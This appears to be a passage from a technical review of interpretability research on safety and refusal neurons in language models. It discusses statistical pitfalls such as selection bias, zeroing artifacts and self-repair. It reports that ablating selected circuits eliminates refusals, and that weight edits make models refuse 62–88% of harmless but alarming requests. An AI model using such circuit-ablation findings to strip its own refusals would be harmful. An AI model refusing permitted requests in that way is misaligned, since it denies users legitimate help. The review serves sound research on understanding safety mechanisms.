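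The concern is greater for refusal. Zhao and colleagues used zeroing both to find their safety units and to test them, and a unit with a large constant output would easily pass their threshold on every harmful query. This could help explain the large overlap that Zhang and colleagues found between the top units for harmful and ordinary prompts. The small losses in general accuracy suggest that zeroing did not simply break the models, but these constant outputs could still have pushed specifically towards refusal. Wei and colleagues' removal of single weights raises the same issue, because a weight whose input has a non-zero average also contributes a constant.

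A matched random control partly separates the role of the selected neurons from the general effect of zeroing. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed a selected safety circuit in three models, then zeroed one random set of the same size in each. In Llama-3-8B, refusals fell from 55% to 0% with the circuit and to 38% with the random set. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they fell from 61% to under 1% with the circuit and to 23% with the random set. The random sets reproduced 32% and 64% of the circuit's effect. In Mistral, the random set raised refusals from 36% to 42%, so the effect of zeroing arbitrary components is hard to predict. The control is also incomplete if the selected neurons are more active than the random ones, because zeroing then changes them more. A stricter control would match the neurons by average activation as well as by layer.

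Chen and colleagues' patching result avoids the problem with zeros, but it doesn't show whether constant values would work too. Holding each neuron at its average activation after DPO, as Yang and colleagues did, would show how much of the 83% share comes from a general shift in activity alone. If constants worked nearly as well, the safety neurons might be making the model more cautious about everything, and the model would probably refuse more harmless requests too.

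## What goes wrong when neurons are chosen and tested on the same data?

If researchers pick neurons because they had a large effect on certain prompts, then measure the effect on the same prompts, the result will usually be too high. The measured effect can be large even when none of the neurons matters. Statisticians call this selection bias, and comparing the neurons with a random set does not reveal it. The best-known studies of toxicity and safety neurons mostly avoid the most obvious form of this mistake, because they chose neurons with one dataset and tested them on another. Subtler forms are more common, such as using the test results to decide how many neurons to include.

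### An example in which no neuron matters

Suppose a model has 350,000 MLP neurons, about as many as Llama-2-7B, and none of them affects refusals on average. A researcher ablates each neuron in turn and records the average change in the gap between refusing and agreeing logits over a sample of prompts. These averages won't be exactly zero, because the sample may happen to include prompts on which a neuron makes a small difference. The typical size of this chance error is the standard error.

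If the errors follow a bell curve, the 100 highest scores all lie above about 3.445 standard errors, and their average is

φ(3.445) / (100 / 350,000) ≈ 3.7 standard errors

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Taken alone, a score of 3.7 standard errors would be strong evidence of an effect. On fresh prompts, the same 100 neurons would average about zero.

The error grows when the researcher ablates all 100 neurons together. If each neuron's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, and the sample has 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.1/√200, or about 0.007 logits, so each chosen neuron seems to contribute about 0.026 logits. If the contributions add up, ablating the set shifts the gap by 2.6 logits on these prompts and by roughly zero on new ones. With 20,000 prompts, the spurious shift would be 0.26 logits.

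A matched random control makes the result more misleading when neurons are chosen and tested on the same prompts. Nobody picked the random neurons for their effect on those prompts, so ablating them does almost nothing, and the chosen set appears specific as well as powerful. Both sets need to be tested on new prompts.

Some neurons in a real model do affect refusals, and selection then exaggerates how much. Let the true effects have variance τ² and the chance errors variance s², with both following bell curves centred on zero. A neuron with a measured effect e has an expected true effect of

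e × τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the two variances are equal, the true effects of the top neurons are about half the measured ones. With ten times as many prompts, s² would fall to a tenth, and the true effects would be about 91% of the measured ones.

### The same mistake in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem around 2009. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for activity. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. With a common threshold (p < 0.001), they found a cluster of "active" voxels in its brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so this threshold would produce about 130 false positives. Once they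 corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds.

Bennett and colleagues distinguish between running many tests without correction, which causes this error, and measuring an effect on the same data used to select it. Correcting for the number of tests makes it less likely that a scan will falsely detect brain activity in a dead fish, but the effects measured in the voxels that pass are still inflated.

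Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called the use of the same data for selection and testing "double dipping". They checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found it in 57 (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

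To show how large it could be, they took scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They selected voxels using all the scans, then split the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels with independent data instead, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that result had come from double dipping. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

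The original analysis had separate training and test halves, but the selection step had already used both. A study of neurons can go wrong in the same way if it selects neurons using all of its prompts and holds some out only for a later step.

### When a causal test inherits the bias

Choosing and testing neurons on the same data is a problem that arose with correlations, but it also affects ablation and patching, even though these methods change the model. A language model that always writes its most probable next token gives the same answer every time, so repeating an ablation on the same prompts reproduces a lucky result exactly. The effect on those prompts is real, but it doesn't carry over to others.

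How much bias a causal test inherits depends on what the researcher used to choose the neurons. Let ρ be the correlation between the chance error in the selection score and the chance error in the test. If both follow bell curves, the expected bias for the top 100 neurons in the example is

ρ × 3.7 standard errors

When neurons are selected by the measured effect itself, ρ is 1 and the estimate has the full selection bias. When they are selected by change in activation, ρ is probably much smaller. A neuron's activation can differ greatly between two models without making the answers any safer, so ranking neurons by that difference doesn't systematically favour those whose safety scores were high by chance. Selecting neurons by their value vectors, as Lee and colleagues did, also leaves little room for chance results on the test prompts to affect the choice.

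But ρ need not be zero. If a small sample happens to contain many questions about drugs, neurons that respond to drugs may show large changes in activation, and patching them may help on exactly those questions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed in a similar simulation that selecting by one measure can bias a test of another. They simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D, selected voxels by the difference between A and D, and then tested for a difference between A and B on the same data. The test gave a false positive at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, when about 5 would be expected.

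### Less obvious leaks

A study that chooses its neurons on separate prompts can still let the test data influence the result, for example by using that data to decide how many neurons to include. Chen and colleagues chose 20,000 neurons because recovery on Beavertails passed 90% at about that number, so their figure of over 90% on Beavertails partly reflects that choice. The other three test sets give a fairer estimate because they weren't used to choose the number. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the number on a validation set, which is data kept out of the final test. Better still, they can report results across the full range of sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate a model's mechanisms, scores each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results.

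Choosing an intervention's strength on the test data can also inflate its measured effect. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 settings of their refusal edits on 500 test prompts and reported the best. If every setting had a true refusal rate of 85%, each measured rate would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and the best of 36 independent results would average about 3.4 points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the settings were tested on the same prompts and their results are correlated. An error of a few points is small next to a rise from 49% to over 80%, but it could change which of two similar methods looks better. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the strength of their subtraction to match the DPO model's perplexity, without using the toxicity score.

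Replacement values can also contain information from the test data, as when a researcher holds neurons at their average activations over the test prompts. The average should come from other prompts. Grouping neurons by their starting activity can also mislead. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers sort neurons by how active they are before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones have become more active. Some of the quiet neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity would have risen anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting neurons with one set of measurements and calculating the change from another.

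The selection method and the judge can share a weakness even when they don't share prompts. Eswar and colleagues chose rows of weights by their effect on the first tokens of phrases such as "I must decline". The classifier that judged the answers is also sensitive to such phrases, so an edit that only taught the model to open with them could pass. They argue that this is unlikely because the edits also worked on SorryBench, a benchmark with 45 harm categories that they had not used for selection. Refusal rates there were between 76% and 98% for the hate and crime edits. But a model that opened every answer with a refusal phrase would do well on SorryBench too. On OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, so the edits made the model refuse much more broadly. Eswar and colleagues say that the definitive check would be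 a judge that recognises many kinds of refusal. People could also read a sample of the full answers.

Prompts for selection and testing often come from the same benchmark, where they may share templates and topics or even be near-copies. A random split then tests whether the neurons work on more prompts of that kind. The neurons may not work as well on other categories of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the rows that Eswar and colleagues selected for hate and for crime had an overlap of 0.445 (the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either). Each of these sets had an overlap of at most 0.13 with the rows for medical or legal requests. Success on hate speech is therefore weak evidence about medical advice. Researchers can address both problems by holding out whole benchmarks and whole categories for testing.

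Mueller and colleagues go further in their benchmark, MIB, where each task has separate data for training, validation and public testing, as well as a private test set that users never see. Users upload their results, and the benchmark scores them. One task uses sentences like those in Li and Janson's experiment, where one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The private test set for this task contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. But none of MIB's four tasks involves refusal or toxicity, so it has no equivalent test set for studies of safety neurons.

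A smaller study, *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), used separate data for each step of choosing and testing attention heads. It used the same kind of sentence to study a stage early in training when models prefer the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin screened all the heads on one set of prompts, and 21 of 144 passed in a model with 160 million parameters. They ranked the heads that passed on another set and froze the list. They then split the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with no overlap, using one to calculate replacement values and the other to measure the effect.

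Replacing the outputs of the frozen heads moved the logits towards the right name in all four models, by 0.18 to 0.80. Dahiya and Blondin estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates before individual sentences, because sentences with the same template are not independent evidence, and treating them as independent might have made the results look more certain than they were. On a stricter measure that also included an unrelated third name, the result was clearly above zero in only two of the four models.

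### Which toxicity and safety studies used separate data?

The table covers the data behind four of the main studies.

| Study | Data used to choose neurons | Data used for testing | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity | 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts | Little, since perplexity set the strength |
| Yang and colleagues, toxic neurons | Jigsaw comments | The same 1,199 prompts | Patched values come from the test prompts |
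| Yang and colleagues, four groups | The 1,199 test prompts | The same 1,199 prompts | Both the groups and the patched values come from the test prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 prompts from HH-RLHF-Harmless | Four other datasets | Set size comes from one of the four |
| Eswar and colleagues | Training part of CAST, a set of paired harmful and harmless requests | Test part of CAST, plus SorryBench | Best of 36 settings; shared refusal phrases |

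Only the four neuron groups of Yang and colleagues were chosen and tested on the same prompts. Each activation there is an average over about 24,000 tokens, so chance affects it less than it would in a small sample. Choosing and testing on the same data is therefore unlikely to explain the main results on toxicity and safety neurons. Choosing the set size or strength probably adds a few points in some cases.

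The risk is greater for methods that ablate neurons one at a time and keep those with the largest effect, especially when they use few prompts. Zhao and colleagues found their safety units this way, but they required each unit to pass a threshold on every query, which would rarely happen by chance.

### An audit of "hallucination neurons"

Separate test data shows whether the selected neurons' effect is real, but not whether other neurons could also produce it. The most complete audit of this kind, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), concerns hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) rather than safety. It re-examined a 2025 claim that a very small set of MLP neurons detects and controls hallucinations.

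Cavus and colleagues studied Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, each of which has 348,160 MLP neurons. They took questions from the datasets TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches), and had each model answer every question ten times. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and discarded the rest.

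They then trained a classifier to predict the label from how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. The classifier had an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero. The "hallucination neurons" were those with non-zero weights, between two and nine in each case. In Gemma, these neurons predicted hallucinations in held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, where 0.5 is chance.

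An L1 penalty has a known weakness. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data can decide which. The audit therefore has five diagnostics, mostly designed to find out whether other neurons would have served as well. These are the results for Gemma:

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of the set have a correlation above 0.7 with an outside neuron | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
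| Repeating the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ, 0.45 on NQ-Open |
| Refitting with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons | Less than 50% of the set also rank at the top | 10%, 25% and 0% |
| Suppressing the set, compared with random neurons in the same layers | No numerical threshold | On TriviaQA, accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points, and by 1.4 with random neurons |
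| Repeating the selection on other datasets | Average overlap at or near zero | TriviaQA shares 4 neurons with BioASQ and 1 with NQ-Open; no neuron appears in all three sets |

The correlation diagnostic takes the highest of some 348,000 values, so it could also produce false alarms. With 100 examples and roughly bell-shaped activations, the highest correlation expected by chance would be about 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 therefore leaves a reasonable margin unless the sample is very small.

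Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict hallucinations and have a larger causal effect than random neurons, but are not the only location of the behaviour. The claims about prediction and location are well supported. A classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ, although only four neurons were selected on both datasets. The information seems to be spread over many similar neurons, and each fit selects a small sample of them.

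The causal evidence for the hallucination neurons is weak. On TriviaQA, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random ones lowered it to 48.2%, more than half of the same drop. On BioASQ, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with the chosen neurons suppressed and rose by 1.8 with random ones suppressed. The significance tests compare suppression with no intervention, so they don't show that the chosen neurons differ from random ones. Oddly, suppressing hallucination neurons made the models less accurate, possibly because the selection includes neurons that predict correct answers as well as neurons that predict false ones.

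Researchers would have to run the same audit on safety neurons to learn whether they would fail it. Some of the diagnostics might give better results, because Chen and colleagues' change score keeps two similar neurons if both changed a lot, whereas an L1 penalty would tend to drop one. Chen and colleagues' overlap of more than 95% across training seeds isn't comparable with the audit's 0.45 to 0.69, because the audit varied the data used for selection. A direct comparison would require repeating the safety-neuron ranking on resampled prompts and on prompts from other datasets. Cavus and colleagues also describe their thresholds as rules of thumb and did not check whether suppression damaged the models' general ability.

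### Testing the method on a model with nothing to find

Another check, suggested by the salmon experiment, is to run the entire analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. In one of its own examples, a probe for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews did better than guessing even when BERT, an older language model, had random weights.

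The paper proposes a test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised versions, and count how many of the randomised versions score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised versions, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

In the paper's comparison with 100 randomised copies, no layer of the trained BERT was significantly better at sentiment, although all of them beat guessing by a wide margin. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison distinguishes this information from what the trained layers compute.

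The test can also confirm a finding. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the location of places from their names. The word vectors at the input alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had improved the prediction.

Of the controls suggested in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, shuffled labels would suit safety neurons better than random weights. A network with random weights writes gibberish and has no refusals to restore, so it would be too easy a comparison. To shuffle the labels, researchers could run DPO on the same pairs of answers after randomly swapping which answer in each pair is preferred, then choose the 20,000 neurons that changed most and patch them. If patching still made the original model safer, the method would be detecting something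 other than safety training. This control would be stricter than patching random neurons because it would repeat the selection step on the shuffled data.

### Controlling false discoveries

Researchers who want to make claims about individual neurons also need to correct for the number of tests. Testing 350,000 neurons at p < 0.001 would produce about 350 false positives if none had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% would require p < 0.00000014 for each neuron, or an effect of more than five standard errors. This threshold often misses neurons with small effects. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons.

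Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled this rate with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method creates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. It then trains a classifier on the originals and copies together. If a feature is irrelevant, its copy should get the larger weight about half the time. The number of copies that outweigh their originals by a wide margin therefore estimates how many originals outweigh their copies by that much through chance alone.

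Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With a 10% target for false discoveries, the method selected 129 features, of which no more than about 13 should be false on average. This guarantee depends on a good model of how the features vary, and Enkhbayar assumed a bell curve, which poorly fits features that are zero on many inputs.

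The claim that the other 75% of features are noise is also too strong, since a feature with a small effect can fail the test. The knockoffs tested whether a feature predicts the label, not whether changing it would alter the model's output. An equivalent causal test for safety neurons would ablate or patch each neuron and correct the results for multiple testing. The neurons that passed would still tend to look stronger than they are, so their effects would have to be measured again on new prompts.

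## If a neuron set is sufficient, is it also necessary, specific or unique?

A sufficient neuron set need not be necessary, specific or unique, and in the clearest experiments on refusal it is not unique. Eswar and colleagues made language models refuse harmful requests by removing either of two sets of weights with few members in common. Li and Subramani studied tasks such as arithmetic and question answering, not safety, and found neurons that mattered much more for one task than for others. But those neurons made up only about 4% of the ones that ranked highest on a typical example. In a simple model with a threshold, a set can pass several tests even though other sets would pass them too.

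### Ten neurons and a threshold

Suppose ten neurons each add the same amount to a refusal signal, and a model refuses whenever at least six of them are active. If all ten are off, switching on any six produces a refusal. The number of such sets is

10! / (6! × 4!) = 210

and no smaller set will do. If all ten are on, switching off any five leaves only five, so the model stops refusing. There are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 of these sets, and again nothing smaller works.

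Suppose a researcher tests one of the 210 sets of six. Patching it produces refusals, so it is sufficient. Ablating it leaves four active neurons, so refusals stop and the set is also necessary. If the model has 10,000 neurons, a random set of six has only a 0.6% chance of including even one of the ten, so the matched random control will almost certainly have no effect. The set passes all three tests, as would any of the other 209.

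Testing neurons one at a time leads to a different error. If any one of the ten is removed, the model still refuses with the remaining nine, so all ten look irrelevant.

Searching again with the first set excluded can also make that set look unique when it isn't. Only four of the ten neurons remain, so the second search fails. But 24 other sets work, each made by swapping one of the original six neurons for one of the remaining four. Researchers would find these only by replacing a few neurons at a time.

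If n neurons contribute equally and a behaviour has a threshold of t neurons, any t of them are enough to produce it, and removing any n − t + 1 stops it. For example, if a refusal requires nine out of ten neurons, removing any two prevents it. A high threshold could therefore partly explain why Chen and colleagues needed a much larger set to restore safe behaviour than Zhao and colleagues needed to break it.

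The size of a sufficient set also depends on the starting model. If three of the ten neurons are already active, activating any three of the other seven is enough, so the mechanism seems to need three neurons instead of six.

Neurons in a real model are unlikely to contribute equally, but even a dominant neuron can be unnecessary. Suppose one of the ten neurons counts as much as five others and the refusal threshold stays at six. That neuron and any one other are enough for a refusal, so it can look central to the mechanism. But the other nine also pass the threshold without it.

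### Backup components

Removing one neuron from the threshold model leaves the others unchanged, but in a real language model, the outputs of other components can change in response. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change as a result.

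In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

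At that rate, ablating a component that contributes 1.0 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.3, so it looks less important than a component that contributes 0.4 and has no backup. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component doesn't matter.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured

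self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution. Self-repair occurred in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Multiplying every ablation result by the same factor therefore wouldn't correct for self-repair.

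Part of the repair needs no backup component at all. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a model divides it by a measure of its overall size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then with later components held fixed

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

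If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks slightly so that r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling alone repairs more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair overall.

Zeroing can make this worse. Rushing and Nanda tested one head on the tokens where it mattered most. The stream shrank every time they zeroed the head, and 91% of the time when they replaced its output with one from unrelated text. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. So zeroing can understate a component's importance as well as exaggerate it.

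Some compensation happens even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, which means that if the two outputs have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the strength of a layer's output was changed, the next layer's correction changed to match.

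A neuron that pushes towards toxic text may therefore influence the final output less than its value vector suggests. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, and Yang and colleagues' toxic neurons reproduced a larger share of DPO's effect in GPT-2 than in their other three models, which all come from families that do show it. Correction between layers might contribute to this difference, but the models differ in many other ways.

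There is some evidence that refusal has backup features too. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some features involved in refusal stay inactive until others are suppressed.

Self-repair makes negative results harder to interpret than positive ones. If ablating a set stops most refusals, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it does so despite any compensation. If refusals continue, the set may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss. Partial results are uncertain for the same reason. In *Perturbation Probing*, 36% of the refusal gap remained after ablation. Other neurons may have produced that remainder all along, or they may have started only after the ablation. Researchers could distinguish these cases by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation.

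### A reproducible ranking can be wrong

Eswar and colleagues found that some of the most reproducible rankings were among the least useful. They ranked rows of the weight matrices in attention and MLP layers. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output, and setting the row to zero makes that number zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these rows.

They compared seven ways of ranking rows by importance, which they call selectors:

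- Random order
- Magnitude, the average size of the weights in a row
- Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input
- Mean activation, the average size of the row's output
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides the credit for it among the units in each earlier layer
- Integrated gradients (IG), which adds up how sensitive the output is to a unit as the input moves from zero to its actual value
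- A consensus of LRP and IG, which averages their ranks

If a ranking is valid, removing the rows at the bottom should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues removed the lowest 30% and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. To check reproducibility, they calculated each ranking from 8 samples of text and again from 128, then correlated the two. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any removal:

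| Selector | Correlation between rankings | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

Guessing uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so Wanda and mean activation left the model predicting worse than chance. The magnitude ranking does not use any text, so it is fully reproducible, but it did worse than random order (about 1,050,000 against 762,000).

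Properties such as the size of a row's weights or its usual activity barely change from one sample to another, whether or not they have much to do with importance, so a ranking based on them can be reproducible without being accurate. More data doesn't necessarily help. Going from 8 samples to 128 improved LRP's result from 1,092 to 830, but Wanda's got worse, from about 197,000 to 360,000. However, IG was both more reproducible than LRP and more accurate about which rows the model could do without.

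Chen and colleagues' safety neurons overlap by more than 95% across training seeds. This shows that their method keeps finding the same neurons, as Wanda also does with rows, but it doesn't show that those neurons affect safety. The evidence for that comes from patching them.

### Making models refuse by removing weights

Eswar and colleagues then asked whether the selectors could find rows that affect refusal. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. They estimated how much each row favoured agreeing over refusing, and gave high scores to rows that did so more on the harmful request than on its harmless partner. They subtracted a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text, then set the highest-scoring rows to zero. If the scores were right, the model would refuse more harmful requests.

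They tested LRP, IG and random order on four chat models, but tested mean activation and the consensus only on Llama-3.1-8B. Before the edits, that model refused 49% of the test requests about hate and 2% of those about legal matters. Editing the rows chosen by LRP, IG or the consensus raised refusals to between 82% and 95% for hate and crime. Editing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered refusals for hate to 12%, so those rows apparently included some that support refusal.

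Eswar and colleagues made three layer-matched random sets for each category to test whether the exact rows mattered or only the layers they came from. The table shows the average result for these controls and two unwanted side effects of the LRP edits. Before the edits, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 30% of harmless requests that sound harmful and solved 51% of school mathematics problems.

| Category | Rows removed | Harmful requests refused: LRP rows / random rows | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Mathematics problems solved |
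|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% / 27.4% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% / 26.4% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% / 4.3% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% / 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% / 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

Removing the LRP rows clearly had an effect that removing random rows from the same layers did not. But the gap between the two results can overstate how much removing the LRP rows increased refusal. In the hate category, the gap is 54 points, but refusal rose only about 33 points from the unedited model's 49%. The rest of the gap arises because removing random rows lowered refusal below that 49%.

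The controls for the medical and legal categories are much weaker evidence. In the earlier perplexity tests, removing a random 10% of rows from the base version of this model raised its perplexity to about 40,000. A model with perplexity that high writes nonsense, which a classifier is unlikely to count as a refusal. The LRP edits for these two categories also damaged the model badly. Its perplexities were 40 and 50, and it solved no mathematics problems.

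Even at 2%, the comparison is not quite fair, because the selection method penalised rows that matter for ordinary text and the random controls did not. Editing a random 2% of rows gave a perplexity of 32, compared with 13 for the LRP edits in the hate and crime categories. A stricter control would use random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as the selected ones.

Eswar and colleagues chose the strength of each edit on the test requests and describe no separate validation set, so the refusal rates are probably a few points too high, but this can't explain a gap of 66 points for crime. An edit normally qualified only if the edited model refused no more than 10% of 500 matched harmless requests and its perplexity was at or below 100.

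The choice of test for over-refusal matters more. Models with the LRP edits refused at most 4.2% of the harmless requests used to set the limit, but 62% to 88% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which are harmless but sound alarming. Those requests are meant to be difficult, but they test whether a model can recognise harm instead of reacting to alarming words. An edit that leads a model to refuse 88% of them has made it refuse more often without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

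Perplexity was also a poor indicator of the damage to mathematics. It rose by only two to four points in the hate and crime categories, while accuracy on mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points across the three attribution methods. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 6 to 9 points. Random edits reduced mathematics accuracy by even more, 43 to 51 points, so the selected rows have a more specific effect than random ones. But they are not specific to refusal, because editing them also damages other abilities considerably.

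### Two sets with little in common

LRP and IG both produced refusals, but they ranked mostly different rows highest. Eswar and colleagues report an overlap (shared rows divided by all rows in either list) of 3% to 6% between the two methods' top 1% of rows, for every model and category. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.5%, so the methods agree more than chance, but only by a few percentage points.

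They describe this as three to six shared rows in every 100, which is slightly too low. If two lists of equal size have an overlap of J, each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its rows with the other, so an overlap of 3% to 6% means that each list shares about 6% to 11% of its rows. The figures compare the top 1% of each ranking, not the exact sets removed. In the hate category for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best LRP edit removed 2% of the rows and the best IG edit removed 0.5%.

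Counting rows may make the two methods look more different than they are. In a gated MLP, two rows from different matrices feed each neuron, and zeroing either one switches the neuron off. If LRP picked one row and IG picked the other, the overlap would be zero even though both edits switched off the same neuron. This could happen often, because those two matrices contain two thirds of all rows in Llama-3.1-8B and 78% of the rows in LRP's top 1%. Repeating the comparison by neuron would show how much of the disagreement remains.

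Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a "redundant subspace" in which many different sets work, and they link this to evidence that refusal has several independent directions. Their result shows that neither set is the only one that works, but redundancy isn't the only explanation. The edits produce refusals by removing rows that help the model comply. If compliance depends on a chain of steps, removing either of two steps will stop it, even if neither has a backup.

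For hate in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's were in the first third. Given these locations, the methods might have found separate contributions, or earlier and later parts of the same process.

Removing the two sets together could help distinguish these explanations. If the sets contribute separately, removing the second should further widen the gap between refusing and agreeing logits, whereas it should add little if they are steps in one chain. Researchers would need to measure this gap rather than count refusals, because once a model refuses, any further effect wouldn't change the count.

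Which method works better also depends on the model. IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but the methods were evenly matched on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues say their tests can establish that a set is sufficient and has more effect than random rows, but not that it is necessary or unique. They don't claim that either method finds the mechanism behind refusal.

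### Specific to a task but different from example to example

Li and Subramani tested whether the same units matter each time a model performs a task. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, copying a colour from a passage into a multiple-choice answer, easier science questions, and harder science questions. All six tasks have short answers that are easy to mark, and none involves toxicity, refusal or any other safety behaviour. The results therefore indicate how neuron sets can behave, but they don't measure safety neurons.

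For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked every MLP neuron by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's neuron set, or "circuit", consisted of the neurons that made the list in at least half of the examples. They then ablated this set on 200 new examples and compared the result with a random set of the same size, using

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the task set) / original accuracy

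Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, 70% without the random set and 30% without the task set. The necessity score is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. A positive score means that removing the task set lowers accuracy more than removing a random one, but the model may still be able to do the task without it.

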